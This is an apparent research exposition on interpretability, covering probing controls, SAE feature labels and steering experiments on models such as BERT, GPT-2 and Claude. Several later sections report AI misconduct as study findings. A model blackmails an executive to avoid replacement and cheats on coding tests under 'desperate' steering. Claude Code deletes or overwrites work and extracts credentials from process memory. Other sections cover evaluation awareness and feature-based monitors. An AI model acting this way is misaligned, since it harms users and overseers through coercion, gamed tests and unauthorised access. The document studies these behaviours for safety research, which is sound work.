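Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that the probe might have done the learning. If the activations preserve the identity of each word, a flexible enough probe can memorise an answer for every word. To measure this, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A random tag has nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. They defined

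$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% accurate on random tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real tags but made the probe much better at memorising random ones.

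Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second layer than on the first (31.4 versus 26.0).

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for not resembling natural language. A control task always gives a word the same tag, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb. The paper proposes a different kind of control, but Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports that later work found the two approaches almost equivalent.

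Researchers have since adapted the idea to other shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest beat this control, which suggests that they detected more than position.

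An SAE feature or a contrast vector can memorise much less than a probe with a hidden layer, so memorisation is less of a worry for feature readings. But even a selective probe shows only that information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes a property, though a model can encode a property without using it.

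### Removing a property to see whether it matters

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses a property by removing that property and checking whether the model got worse. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until a probe did little better than guessing the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

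They applied this to BERT, a model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. The table gives the results for its final layer when BERT could see the word it had to predict. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
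| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase far more often than guessing would, but deleting that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. For named entities, the probe was only about seven points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, yet deleting the information lowered BERT's accuracy by about eleven points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in BERT's accuracy, although six is a small sample.

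The phrase result is weaker evidence than it looks, because BERT could see the word and mostly copy it, which doesn't require much grammar. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as BERT's training usually does, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing phrase starts and phrase ends then lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point each time. The information therefore seems to matter slightly on the task BERT was trained for. The test also measures only what happens after the point of removal, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer used them by the last one.

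Deleting one property can also delete others that go with it. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the correct value of the deleted property and retraining the final step. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the 738 directions deleted in that case had also contained other information.

### Checking a label from both sides

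In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the distinction between presence and use to neuron labels. Their observational test checks whether a neuron is active on all the texts its label describes and on no others. Their interventional test changes the neuron's value and checks whether the output changes as expected from the label.

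"Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons" tested 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, sampled from the best-scoring 0.6%. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the sentences that contained its labelled concept, and only half of the sentences that activated it contained the concept. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday".

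The labels originally scored well because the score came from only ten passages, five of which were the ones that activated the neuron most strongly. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label says "the years 2000 and 2001". Ten passages will rarely include "2001", so the mistake will almost never show up. The same risk applies to any SAE label that nobody has checked beyond its top examples.

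For the interventional test, Huang and colleagues copied neuron values from one run of the model into another. If certain neurons carry the year, copying their values from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. They ran similar tests with verb tenses, capital cities and unit conversions. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though neurons labelled as representing numbers did somewhat better.

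Neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept had far larger effects than those chosen by label. In the first layer, the 20% that tracked it best accounted for 80% of the effect. So the failure was mainly in the labels, and the activations were a useful guide to which neurons mattered. But that 20% was hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

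### Describing a feature by its effects

If labels based on inputs leave out what a feature does, researchers can describe the feature by its outputs instead. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to a feature and asked a language model to describe the tokens it promotes. They considered four versions of the logit lens projection and chose between them by how well the resulting descriptions matched the feature's inputs, which is an odd criterion for a method meant to capture outputs.

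Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use the weights instead of texts or descriptions. They call a feature "semantic" if the tokens it promotes form a tight group, judged by how similarly the top ten tokens are spelled, how similar their vectors are inside the model, and how concentrated the feature's influence is on a few tokens. For example, one feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". In Gemma 2, 24.0% of features in the 2B version and 25.6% in the 9B version passed all three tests.

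The figure of a quarter depends heavily on the cut-offs. Liu and Deng set each one at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features necessarily pass each test. The share passing all three would be 12.5% if the measures were unrelated and 50% if they were perfectly related. The share also varies by layer. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from nearly zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last.

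They then tested the semantic features by ablation. For each one, they took the text that activated it most, set the feature to zero, and measured the change in the score of the token it most promotes. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Removing a non-semantic feature of matching size at the same position changed the score by only 0.02 to 0.13. So the semantic features do affect the output, but the test favours them because it measures each at its strongest and on the token it most promotes. It is weaker evidence about moderate activations on ordinary text.

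Some of the remaining three quarters of the features still affect which tokens the next layer's attention heads draw information from. Liu and Deng identified such features from their weights and removed them at the position the heads were attending from. In the median case, this changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing comparison features did. A feature like this has no obvious output tokens, and the texts that activate it might suggest a label unrelated to its effect.

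### Features with random parts

Random baselines make it doubtful that a clear label shows an SAE has found the model's own units. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, each of the four kinds of SAE accounted for 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions, mostly the common ones, and the best found 43%. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well using directions other than the true ones.

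The true directions in real activations are unknown, so the paper compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had random parts. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values. Another fixed the encoder rows at random values, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. Most of the comparisons used activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features per SAE.

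One copy of GPT-4o mini wrote a label for each feature from the passages that activated it most strongly, and a second copy used the label to predict which of 100 passages activated the feature. The predictions were 90% accurate for the ordinary SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one, compared with 50% for guessing. On a benchmark for editing facts, such as changing the country a model gives for Paris to Japan while leaving the language as French, the ordinary SAE scored 0.72–0.74 in most settings and the soft-frozen one reached 0.78.

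These near-matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, which still leaves room for learning. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a component of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ in a learned direction. The versions with fully fixed parts did clearly worse on some tests. They explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary SAE, and scored around 0.6 on editing facts.

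The SAE with the fixed random encoder matters most for readings, because the encoder determines when a feature is active. About 30% of this SAE's features had labels that scored above 70%. When Korznikov and colleagues picked the single best feature for detecting a concept such as sentiment or the topic of a news story, that feature was 65% accurate in this SAE and 70% accurate in the ordinary one. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

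Researchers can easily underestimate how many features in a large SAE will match a concept by luck. As a simplified example, suppose each feature has an even chance of being active on any text, and a researcher looks for one that is active on all ten texts with a concept and on none of ten without it. Each feature has about a one-in-a-million chance ($1/2^{20}$) of passing, so an SAE with 10 million live features would contain about ten that passed by luck.

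Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, rather than of SAEs themselves. A trained model's activations contain information about the text, so even a random direction can carry some of it. The baselines therefore cast less doubt on whether a well-labelled feature carries information than on whether the model uses it in its computation.

### What a silent feature leaves open

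Critics of readings also warn against the opposite mistake of concluding that the model does not represent a concept because the feature for it is inactive. Anthropic used such inactivity as evidence when it suggested that the broad search before the leaked answer was an accident.

Feature splitting can make feature activations misleading. A small SAE might have a single feature for fear, while a larger one trained on the same activations might have separate features for fear of heights, of illness and of being caught. In a passage about a cliff edge, the feature for fear of being caught would be inactive even though the model represented fear. Neither set of features is obviously correct. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) draw the general conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

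Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature appears to work but fails to activate in specific cases because a narrower feature covers them instead. The sparsity penalty can cause this directly. Suppose a model represents unsafe code and SQL injection, a flaw that lets attackers insert database commands, along perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$, each of length 1. SQL injection is always unsafe, so its activation is $a + b$.

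An SAE could rebuild this with two features, each active at 1, for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. It could also use a single feature with direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, active at $\sqrt{2}$. That is just as accurate, and the penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$, so training favours it. For this to work, the general "unsafe code" feature has to stay silent on SQL injection, which it does if its encoder row is $a - b$:

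$$(a-b)\cdot a = 1 \qquad\qquad (a-b)\cdot(a+b) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The feature would then be active on every kind of unsafe code except SQL injection. All its top-activating texts would support its label, but someone using it to check for unsafe code would miss every SQL injection. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes work by Chanin and colleagues, who found absorption in SAEs trained on real language models and could not remove it by changing the SAE's size or sparsity.

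Bal's own study, from July 2026, found silent features with no such hierarchy. Working alone, Bal audited a toy model that compresses 32 artificial features into eight dimensions and keeps 22 of them. A good SAE had a decoder direction almost parallel to each of the 22, so all 22 counted as recovered by the usual measure. But for two of them, the matching SAE feature was never active in 500 samples that contained the toy model's feature.

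The cause was the arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had found in their toy models, where two features point in opposite directions along one line. The SAE had learned a single feature for the line. One member of the pair gave a positive dot product and activated the SAE feature. The other gave a negative one, which ReLU turned into zero, so the SAE feature could not detect it. Yet the same SAE feature was very effective for steering that second member. Pushing it to a negative value, which it never takes by itself, raised the second member's output by about 200 to 300 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average.

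The abstract's figure of "up to 77%" inert features refers to 17 of the 22 best matches in a deliberately poor SAE, but most of those matches were too far from the true direction to count as recovered. When Bal repeated the experiment with more controlled settings, 18 matches in the poor SAE counted as recovered, and three of those were inert. Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a reasonably close match, too few to estimate a rate for real models, and one of those seven matches was never active on its concept.

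### Why a model might use what it represents

Defenders of feature readings reply that there is some reason a model keeps the information it computes. Space in the activations is limited, and features that share it interfere with one another. In Bal's toy model, which had eight dimensions for 32 features, training dropped the ten least important features completely rather than representing all 32 weakly. If large models are under similar pressure, most of what they represent should be useful for predicting text.

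It is sensible to assume by default that a model learns a feature because the feature is useful, but there are known exceptions. Belinkov discusses an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which some property of language had the same value in every example. Knowing the property could not help the models with their task, but a probe could still predict it from their activations. A feature may also be useful over training as a whole without being used every time it is active. For example, a feature that a model learned because it helps with legal documents may do nothing when it is active in a chat about cooking.

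Tests support the defenders more than the strongest versions of the objection suggest. Removing three of the six properties tested in BERT did much more harm than removing random directions. In GPT-2 XL, the neurons that best tracked a concept also had the largest effects. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues which found that a model's predictions agreed more with a property when that property was easier to extract from the model. Activation evidence can be a good guide on average to what a model uses, even though it fails in particular cases.

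It also greatly reduces the number of features to test. Ablating an SAE feature that is already at zero changes nothing, so a researcher studying one token in Claude 3 Sonnet typically has a few hundred features to test instead of millions. Readable labels can narrow the list further. But the search misses the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which could also affect the output.

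How much the objection matters depends on the claim. A monitor that picks out transcripts for people to read needs only a correlation between its features and misconduct, and it would work just as well if the model never used those features. An explanation of the model's behaviour also needs evidence that the model used them. For example, to show that the model with the leaked answer chose its margin of error because of what the features for avoiding suspicion represent, someone would have to change those features and see whether the margin changed.

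## The case for steering as the test of a reading

Some researchers accept that a reading is only a correlation but think steering can test whether the feature affects what the model does. If a feature stands for desperation and the model uses it, adding the feature should make the model act more desperately, and subtracting it should do the opposite. Similarly, doctors learn more about a medicine by giving it to some patients and withholding it from others than by noticing that people who take it recover, because those people may differ from others in many ways. This kind of trial is easier with a language model than with people, since researchers can run the same text twice and change only the feature.

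Steering also tests the label against evidence that usually wasn't used to choose it. A wrong label is unlikely to predict the effect of steering correctly.

### What adding and removing a feature can show

Adding a feature where it was absent can show that it is sufficient to produce an effect, while removing it where it was present can show that it is necessary, and a feature can be sufficient without being necessary or the reverse.

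Suppose a model adds a safety warning whenever either of two features is active, one for fire and one for poison. Adding the fire feature to a cake recipe produces a warning, so the feature is sufficient. Removing it from a text about burning toxic plastic leaves the warning in place, because the poison feature is still active. Now suppose the model apologises only when two features are active together, one for having made a mistake and one for an annoyed user. Removing the mistake feature prevents the apology, but adding it to a cheerful conversation doesn't produce one.

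A reading concerns what happened in a particular run, so removing a feature usually tests it more directly than adding one. If adding desperation leads a model to commit blackmail, then desperation can cause blackmail, but a model that commits blackmail without steering may do so for other reasons. A researcher who removed the fire feature from the text about plastic and saw no change, however, might conclude that the model doesn't use it, when a second feature was enough to produce the same output. Sometimes removal gives a clear answer, as when Arditi and colleagues stopped models from refusing requests by ablating a single direction.

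Steering with a negative strength can do more than remove a concept. If the residual stream has a projection of 3 on a direction, ablation brings it to 0, but subtracting 5 brings it to −2, which may represent an opposite concept. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude continue a dialogue involving a man whose grandmother has just died. When they steered against the "sad" vector, the man told a friend that he was really excited.

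A sound test also needs controls. Researchers should state the expected change beforehand, because many changes can seem fitting afterwards. They should push equally hard along random or unrelated directions, since any large push may disturb the output. They should also try several strengths, because an effect can reverse as the strength grows, as Anthropic found for some features in Claude Mythos Preview. The steered model must stay coherent and still understand its task. The measured outcome should go beyond the words the feature directly promotes. The "desperate" vector raises the score of the word "desperate", so a desperate tone is weaker evidence than a decision to cheat.

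### Golden Gate Claude

In the best-known demonstration of steering, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic then briefly let the public talk to a version steered this way, called Golden Gate Claude. In a less extreme case, clamping a feature for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge in an answer where it otherwise would not have.

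Templeton and colleagues had labelled these features from texts that activated them, then steered with them in conversations where the features were inactive, so the match between label and effect is good evidence that the label is right. But it shows only that the feature is enough to produce the effect at a strength that never occurred in the data they had collected. It does not show whether the model uses the feature when it processes an ordinary sentence about San Francisco.

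Clamping the code-error feature to a high value on correct code made the model predict an error message. Clamping it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the bug. When the prompt also ended with the marker for a new line of code, the model rewrote the code correctly, although this depended on the exact wording of the prompt. There was also a feature for functions that add numbers. Activating it on code that did something else made the model respond as if the code performed addition.

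The result on faulty code comes closer to showing that the model needs the feature, because the code contained a bug that would normally have activated it. However, an SAE feature cannot fall below zero in an ordinary run, so setting it to a large negative value does more than remove it.

### Steering a model's preferences

The preference experiment in Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares readings and steering on the same texts. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities in eight categories, ranging from helpful and social to unsafe. They asked the model which of two activities it would prefer, (A) or (B), and recorded the letter with the higher score. They asked about every pair in both orders, for a total of 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions.

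They used the answers to calculate an Elo score for each activity. In this rating system, used in chess, beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

The researchers then asked the model separately how it would feel about each activity, and measured the activation of the emotion vectors in its middle layers at the tokens naming the activity. Across the 64 activities, the activation of "blissful" correlated with the Elo score at 0.71, and the activation of "hostile" at −0.74.

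These correlations alone don't show that the model uses the vectors to choose. Fraud may activate the hostility vector because stories about fraud contain hostile people, while the model avoids fraud because of its safety training. To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues split the activities into two groups of 32. They steered only at the tokens of the activities in one group and left the other group unchanged as a control. The added vector was half as long as the average residual stream vector at that layer (a strength of 0.5).

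Steering with "blissful" raised the Elo ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. A gain of 212 points would raise formatting tables to about the level of spending all day on Python code, and a loss of 303 would lower formatting tables to the level of being compared unfavourably to another AI system.

Sofroniew and colleagues repeated this with 35 vectors, chosen to include both positive and negative correlations with preference. The more strongly a vector's activation had correlated with preference, the more steering with it changed preference, and in the same direction. The correlation between a vector's steering effect and its original correlation with preference was 0.85.

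The steering was strong, though, so part of the rise in Elo may have come from the model no longer recognising the activity. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked the steered model to describe defrauding elderly people, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity" at strength 0.3. At 0.5, the strength used in the main experiment, it wrote about brightening someone's day and did not mention the fraud.

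The steering was also probably far outside the normal range. Without steering, the "blissful" values for the 64 activities ran from −0.019 to 0.038. If the steering strength is on the same scale, it was almost nine times the difference between the lowest and highest values.

### Why the two kinds of evidence are stronger together

A simple model shows what each half of the experiment can establish. Let $x$ be a vector's activation on an activity, and let $u$ be everything else that affects how much the model prefers it, such as whether it is harmful. Suppose the preference is

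$$P = \beta x + u$$

where $\beta$ is the effect of the vector. If we plot preference against activation for unsteered activities, the slope of the best-fitting line is

$$\text{slope} = \beta + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,u)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

The slope can be large even if $\beta$ is zero, because $x$ and $u$ may vary together. Steering adds an amount $c$ to $x$. If $u$ stays the same, the preference changes by $\beta c$, which is zero when $\beta$ is zero.

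Steering can fail for a different reason. It may also change $u$, for instance by confusing the model about the activity. But there is no obvious reason for this to produce the same pattern as the correlations. Some of the 35 vectors raised preference and others lowered it, largely as predicted from the unsteered activations. If strong steering only confused the model, we might expect most of the vectors to have similar effects.

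The agreement is still less convincing than 35 separate successes would be, because how well a vector's activation predicted preference depended largely on how pleasant Claude rated the emotion (a correlation of 0.76). The experiment is good evidence that something like pleasantness affects the model's choices, but weaker evidence that bliss in particular does.

Sofroniew and colleagues also repeated the correlation and steering tests for "blissful" and "hostile" at other layers. The correlations barely changed across layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that attention heads there may use the emotion represented at an activity's tokens to choose between the options. Someone who read only a late layer would have found a similar correlation, even though steering there had little effect.

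### Desperation, calm and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude in situations where it might misbehave. In one, it works as a company's email assistant and learns that another AI system will replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it must write a function that sums a list of numbers faster than any honest solution can, but a shortcut would pass the tests. The table gives the rates of blackmail and cheating, with steering at a tenth of the strength used in the preference experiment.

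| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Against "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Against "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven coding tasks of this kind, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered against "desperate" at strength 0.1 and about 70% of the time when steered towards it. In six versions of the blackmail scenario, each run fifty times, the "desperate" vector was more active on the versions that led to more blackmail, even before the model began its reply. Six versions are too few to say how strong this correlation is.

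These results avoid some of the problems with the preference experiment. In a printed example, the model cheated under "desperate" steering but showed no visible emotion, so the vector changed the model's behaviour without making it sound desperate. Steering towards "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so not every unpleasant emotion increases it. The blackmail tests used an earlier version of the model because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

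### Destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

A study in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview found less intuitive effects. Anthropic collected transcripts from internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool. In these transcripts, the model had done something hard to reverse without permission, such as overwriting another developer's work, deleting files nobody had asked it to delete, or changing a live database when the user had only asked a question. Anthropic cut off each transcript just before the destructive action and had an earlier version of the model continue the transcript many times, with and without steering.

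It tried a large set of emotion vectors, SAE features and persona vectors, which are contrast vectors for character traits. Three groups had reliable effects:

| Vectors added | Written deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful traits, such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" | More | Fewer |

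Anthropic had generally found that the model was less likely to do damage when it deliberated first, apparently because deliberating drew its attention to the risks. Anthropic thinks the vectors work mainly by making deliberation more or less likely. This fits the results, but the changes in deliberation and in damage could also have a common cause. One could test this by holding the amount of deliberation fixed and checking whether steering still changed the rate of destructive actions.

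Anthropic then measured the same vectors without steering, comparing the steps just before a destructive action with the steps just before the model stopped to think in otherwise similar transcripts. Before destructive actions, the positive emotion vectors were more active on average, and the negative emotion and careful-trait vectors were less active. These correlations match the effects of steering. But because the harmless transcripts all continued with deliberation, the vectors may predict whether the model will deliberate rather than whether it will do damage.

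Anthropic had not expected positive emotions to make the model more destructive. It suggests that they push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it stop and ruminate, as they can in people. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic proposed it after seeing the result. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards "calm" had also reduced both blackmail and cheating, so someone who saw only the word "peaceful" might well have guessed wrong about whether the vector would make a coding assistant more careful.

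A concept such as peacefulness doesn't predict one definite behaviour, which is a difficulty for the idea that steering should change behaviour "as the concept predicts". A vector could represent peacefulness accurately and still have a surprising effect. Unsteered activations are especially useful here because they give an expectation that doesn't depend on intuitions about emotions.

### Suppressing the idea of being tested

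Steering can also help show whether safety tests can be trusted. A model that behaves well partly because it represents its situation as a test may behave worse in real use. Anthropic examined this in an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview by steering against three contrast vectors. One contrasted prompts by whether an AI agent recognises that it is being tested, another by whether its outputs are monitored, and the third by whether it behaves differently when observed.

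For comparison, Anthropic also steered with vectors made from pairs of similar sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. It steered at every layer with a strength of 0.1, about the highest that kept garbled or odd outputs negligible.

When steered against the three test-related vectors, the model mentioned less often that it might be in a test, a useful check that the intervention reached roughly the right concept. Misaligned behaviour also increased moderately in Anthropic's automated audits, in which another model plays out risky scenarios with Claude and grades the results. It was still less common than in unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

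Cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model increased most. Cooperation with harmful instructions from the operator rose less. Deception of users rose slightly because of small changes in the grades, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The three vectors differed in the size of their effects, and the control vectors had modest or statistically insignificant effects.

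The results support the claim that representing a situation as a test makes the model somewhat less likely to help with misuse. But a model that represents a situation as a test may also represent the user as untrustworthy, and the vectors could partly encode this distrust. Subtracting the distrust would make the model more likely to help with misuse in particular, whether or not it represented the situation as a test. A control vector built from sentences about trains can't rule this out. A better control would be a vector for distrust of a user, built from texts unrelated to tests.

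### A protocol for getting from correlation to cause

The researchers who studied Claude chose their own tests and controls for each experiment. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, proposes a standard procedure with five stages:

1. State in advance what the feature should represent and what result would count against it.
2. Find candidate features, for example with an SAE.
3. Intervene on them to see whether they are necessary, sufficient or neither.
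4. Repeat the tests with different wording and content.
5. Measure how well the features work in practice, including false alarms and missed cases.

Munigety, an independent researcher, tried this on GPT-2 small, whose weights are public. The experiments took about twenty minutes on an ordinary processor, so others can easily repeat them. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. Munigety trained an SAE on the model's activations at the last position of such sentences. For each of 16 names, the SAE had at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the answer, and weakly active or inactive when it was the other name in the sentence.

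The study measured a margin, the score of the correct name minus the score of the other name. Ablating one of the ten most selective features lowered the margin by 0.67 on average when that feature's name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. Ablating fifteen features together lowered the average margin only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still got 98% of the sentences right. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary for it, and suspects that this is typical of language models.

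However, removing these features does not remove all information about the names. The fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations at that position, and the rest may also have helped to identify the answer. The experiment shows that the model did not need these features, but it may still have needed the information they represent.

Munigety also reports that the most selective features tended to have the smallest effects, with a correlation of −0.56 across ten features. This would be a strong reason not to choose features by how cleanly they separate texts, but the sample is small and the measured effects varied between tests. Ablating the feature for "Sid" lowered the margin by 0.34 in this test and by 0.85 in another.

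In the fourth stage, Munigety changed the wording to "After Mary and Tom arrived at the park, it was Tom who handed a book to". The features were still strongly active, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and for "Sid" it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. Ablating a feature in one sentence may therefore overstate how much the model uses it in a reworded version, even if the readings look almost identical.

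The new wording did not make the features worse detectors. Each still perfectly separated sentences where its name was the answer from sentences without that name. This was an easy test, though, because searching for the name would have worked just as well.

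## When steering gives a misleading answer about a feature

Steering a feature can change a model's behaviour and still give a wrong idea of what the feature was doing before steering. Anthropic found an example in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A user of Claude Code asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model had no credentials for signing. When the model reported this, the user replied that it had done this before. The model searched the file system for access tokens, then tried to extract them from the memory of a running process. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off during the session and peaked where the model proposed tools for reading that memory.

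Anthropic had the model continue the session many times while adding or subtracting this feature's direction. Both changes made the search for credentials less common, but for different reasons. When the direction was subtracted, the model never considered looking in the process's memory and went about the task by ordinary means. When it was added, the model often stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused to go on, even at steering strengths well below those that garbled the output. In some other scenarios, moderate steering towards such a feature made the misconduct more common, and stronger steering made it rarer again.

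Anthropic's explanation is that such features have two roles. The feature represents the content of the risky action, so a small increase makes the idea more prominent and the model more likely to act on it. It also has a negative connotation, and a large increase triggers a refusal that overrides the action. As evidence, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with its emotion vectors. The ten most similar all represent unpleasant, intense emotions, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top.

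However, each of those three vectors has a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature, so less than 2% of its squared length lies along the feature's direction ($0.13^2 \approx 0.017$). That is still more than we would expect from two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it doesn't show that the shared part causes the refusals. One could test this by removing the shared part from the steering vector and seeing whether the refusals stop.

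### Why a large push can reverse the effect

Let $R(a)$ be how often the model carries out the risky action when the feature's activation is $a$, and let $a_0$ be its value in the ordinary run. The feature's contribution to that run is

$$R(a_0) - R(0)$$

whereas steering with strength $c$ measures

$$R(a_0 + c) - R(a_0)$$

If $R$ always rises or always falls, these have the same sign for positive $c$. If it rises and then falls, they may not. Here is an invented example in which the model acts if the idea occurs to it and it doesn't refuse:

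| Activation | Idea occurs | Model refuses if it does | Model acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 (ordinary run) | 60% | 10% | 54% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| 8 | 100% | 95% | 5% |

Removing the feature lowers the rate of the action from 54% to 10%, so without steering, the feature makes the action much more likely. Adding the feature at strength 1 also suggests this. But adding it at strength 6 lowers the rate to 5%, so a researcher who tried only that strength would conclude that the feature makes the action less likely.

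The label "unsafe and risky code" was probably right, although the refusals would count against it if we assumed that adding a feature should produce more of whatever its label describes. For the credentials session, subtracting the feature is more informative, because the result suggests that the feature contributed to the search. This is still uncertain, because subtracting a fixed amount can push the activations past the point where the feature is absent.

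A steering result from one version of a model may not hold for another. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training.

### A feature with two voices

The strength needed to change a model's behaviour is sometimes close to the strength that breaks it. Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that steering had a "sweet spot", outside which the model became less capable. They also found that steering had side effects, and that some features had effects that did not match the texts that activated them. This summary of their work follows Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), who argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that most steering tests cover too little of the available range.

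Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering with that feature alone, at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with single features, several features together, and random directions, each at a range of strengths from strongly negative to strongly positive. They did this on three small open models with public SAEs, and released their outputs and code.

One feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B was most active on replies in which the model denied having thoughts or emotions, so it was labelled "AI self-disclaimer". The model was then steered with this feature while being asked questions such as "Are you sentient?" The table compares the feature with one for humans creating art, which was tested on other prompts.

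| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer feature: replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Art feature: replies with philosophical words | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

Adding more of the art feature produces more philosophical vocabulary, roughly as expected, until the replies begin to break down. But adding the disclaimer feature at +500 unexpectedly made disclaimers much rarer, and the model instead described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Disclaimers also vanished at −1000, so someone who had steered only at that strength would have considered the label confirmed.

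This example is less convincing because most of the contemplative replies were repetitive. A feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B, whose label was also about disclaimers, gives a clearer example. Steering against it at −200 reduced the share of replies with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%. The share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 6% to 100%, and the text was about as varied as normal.

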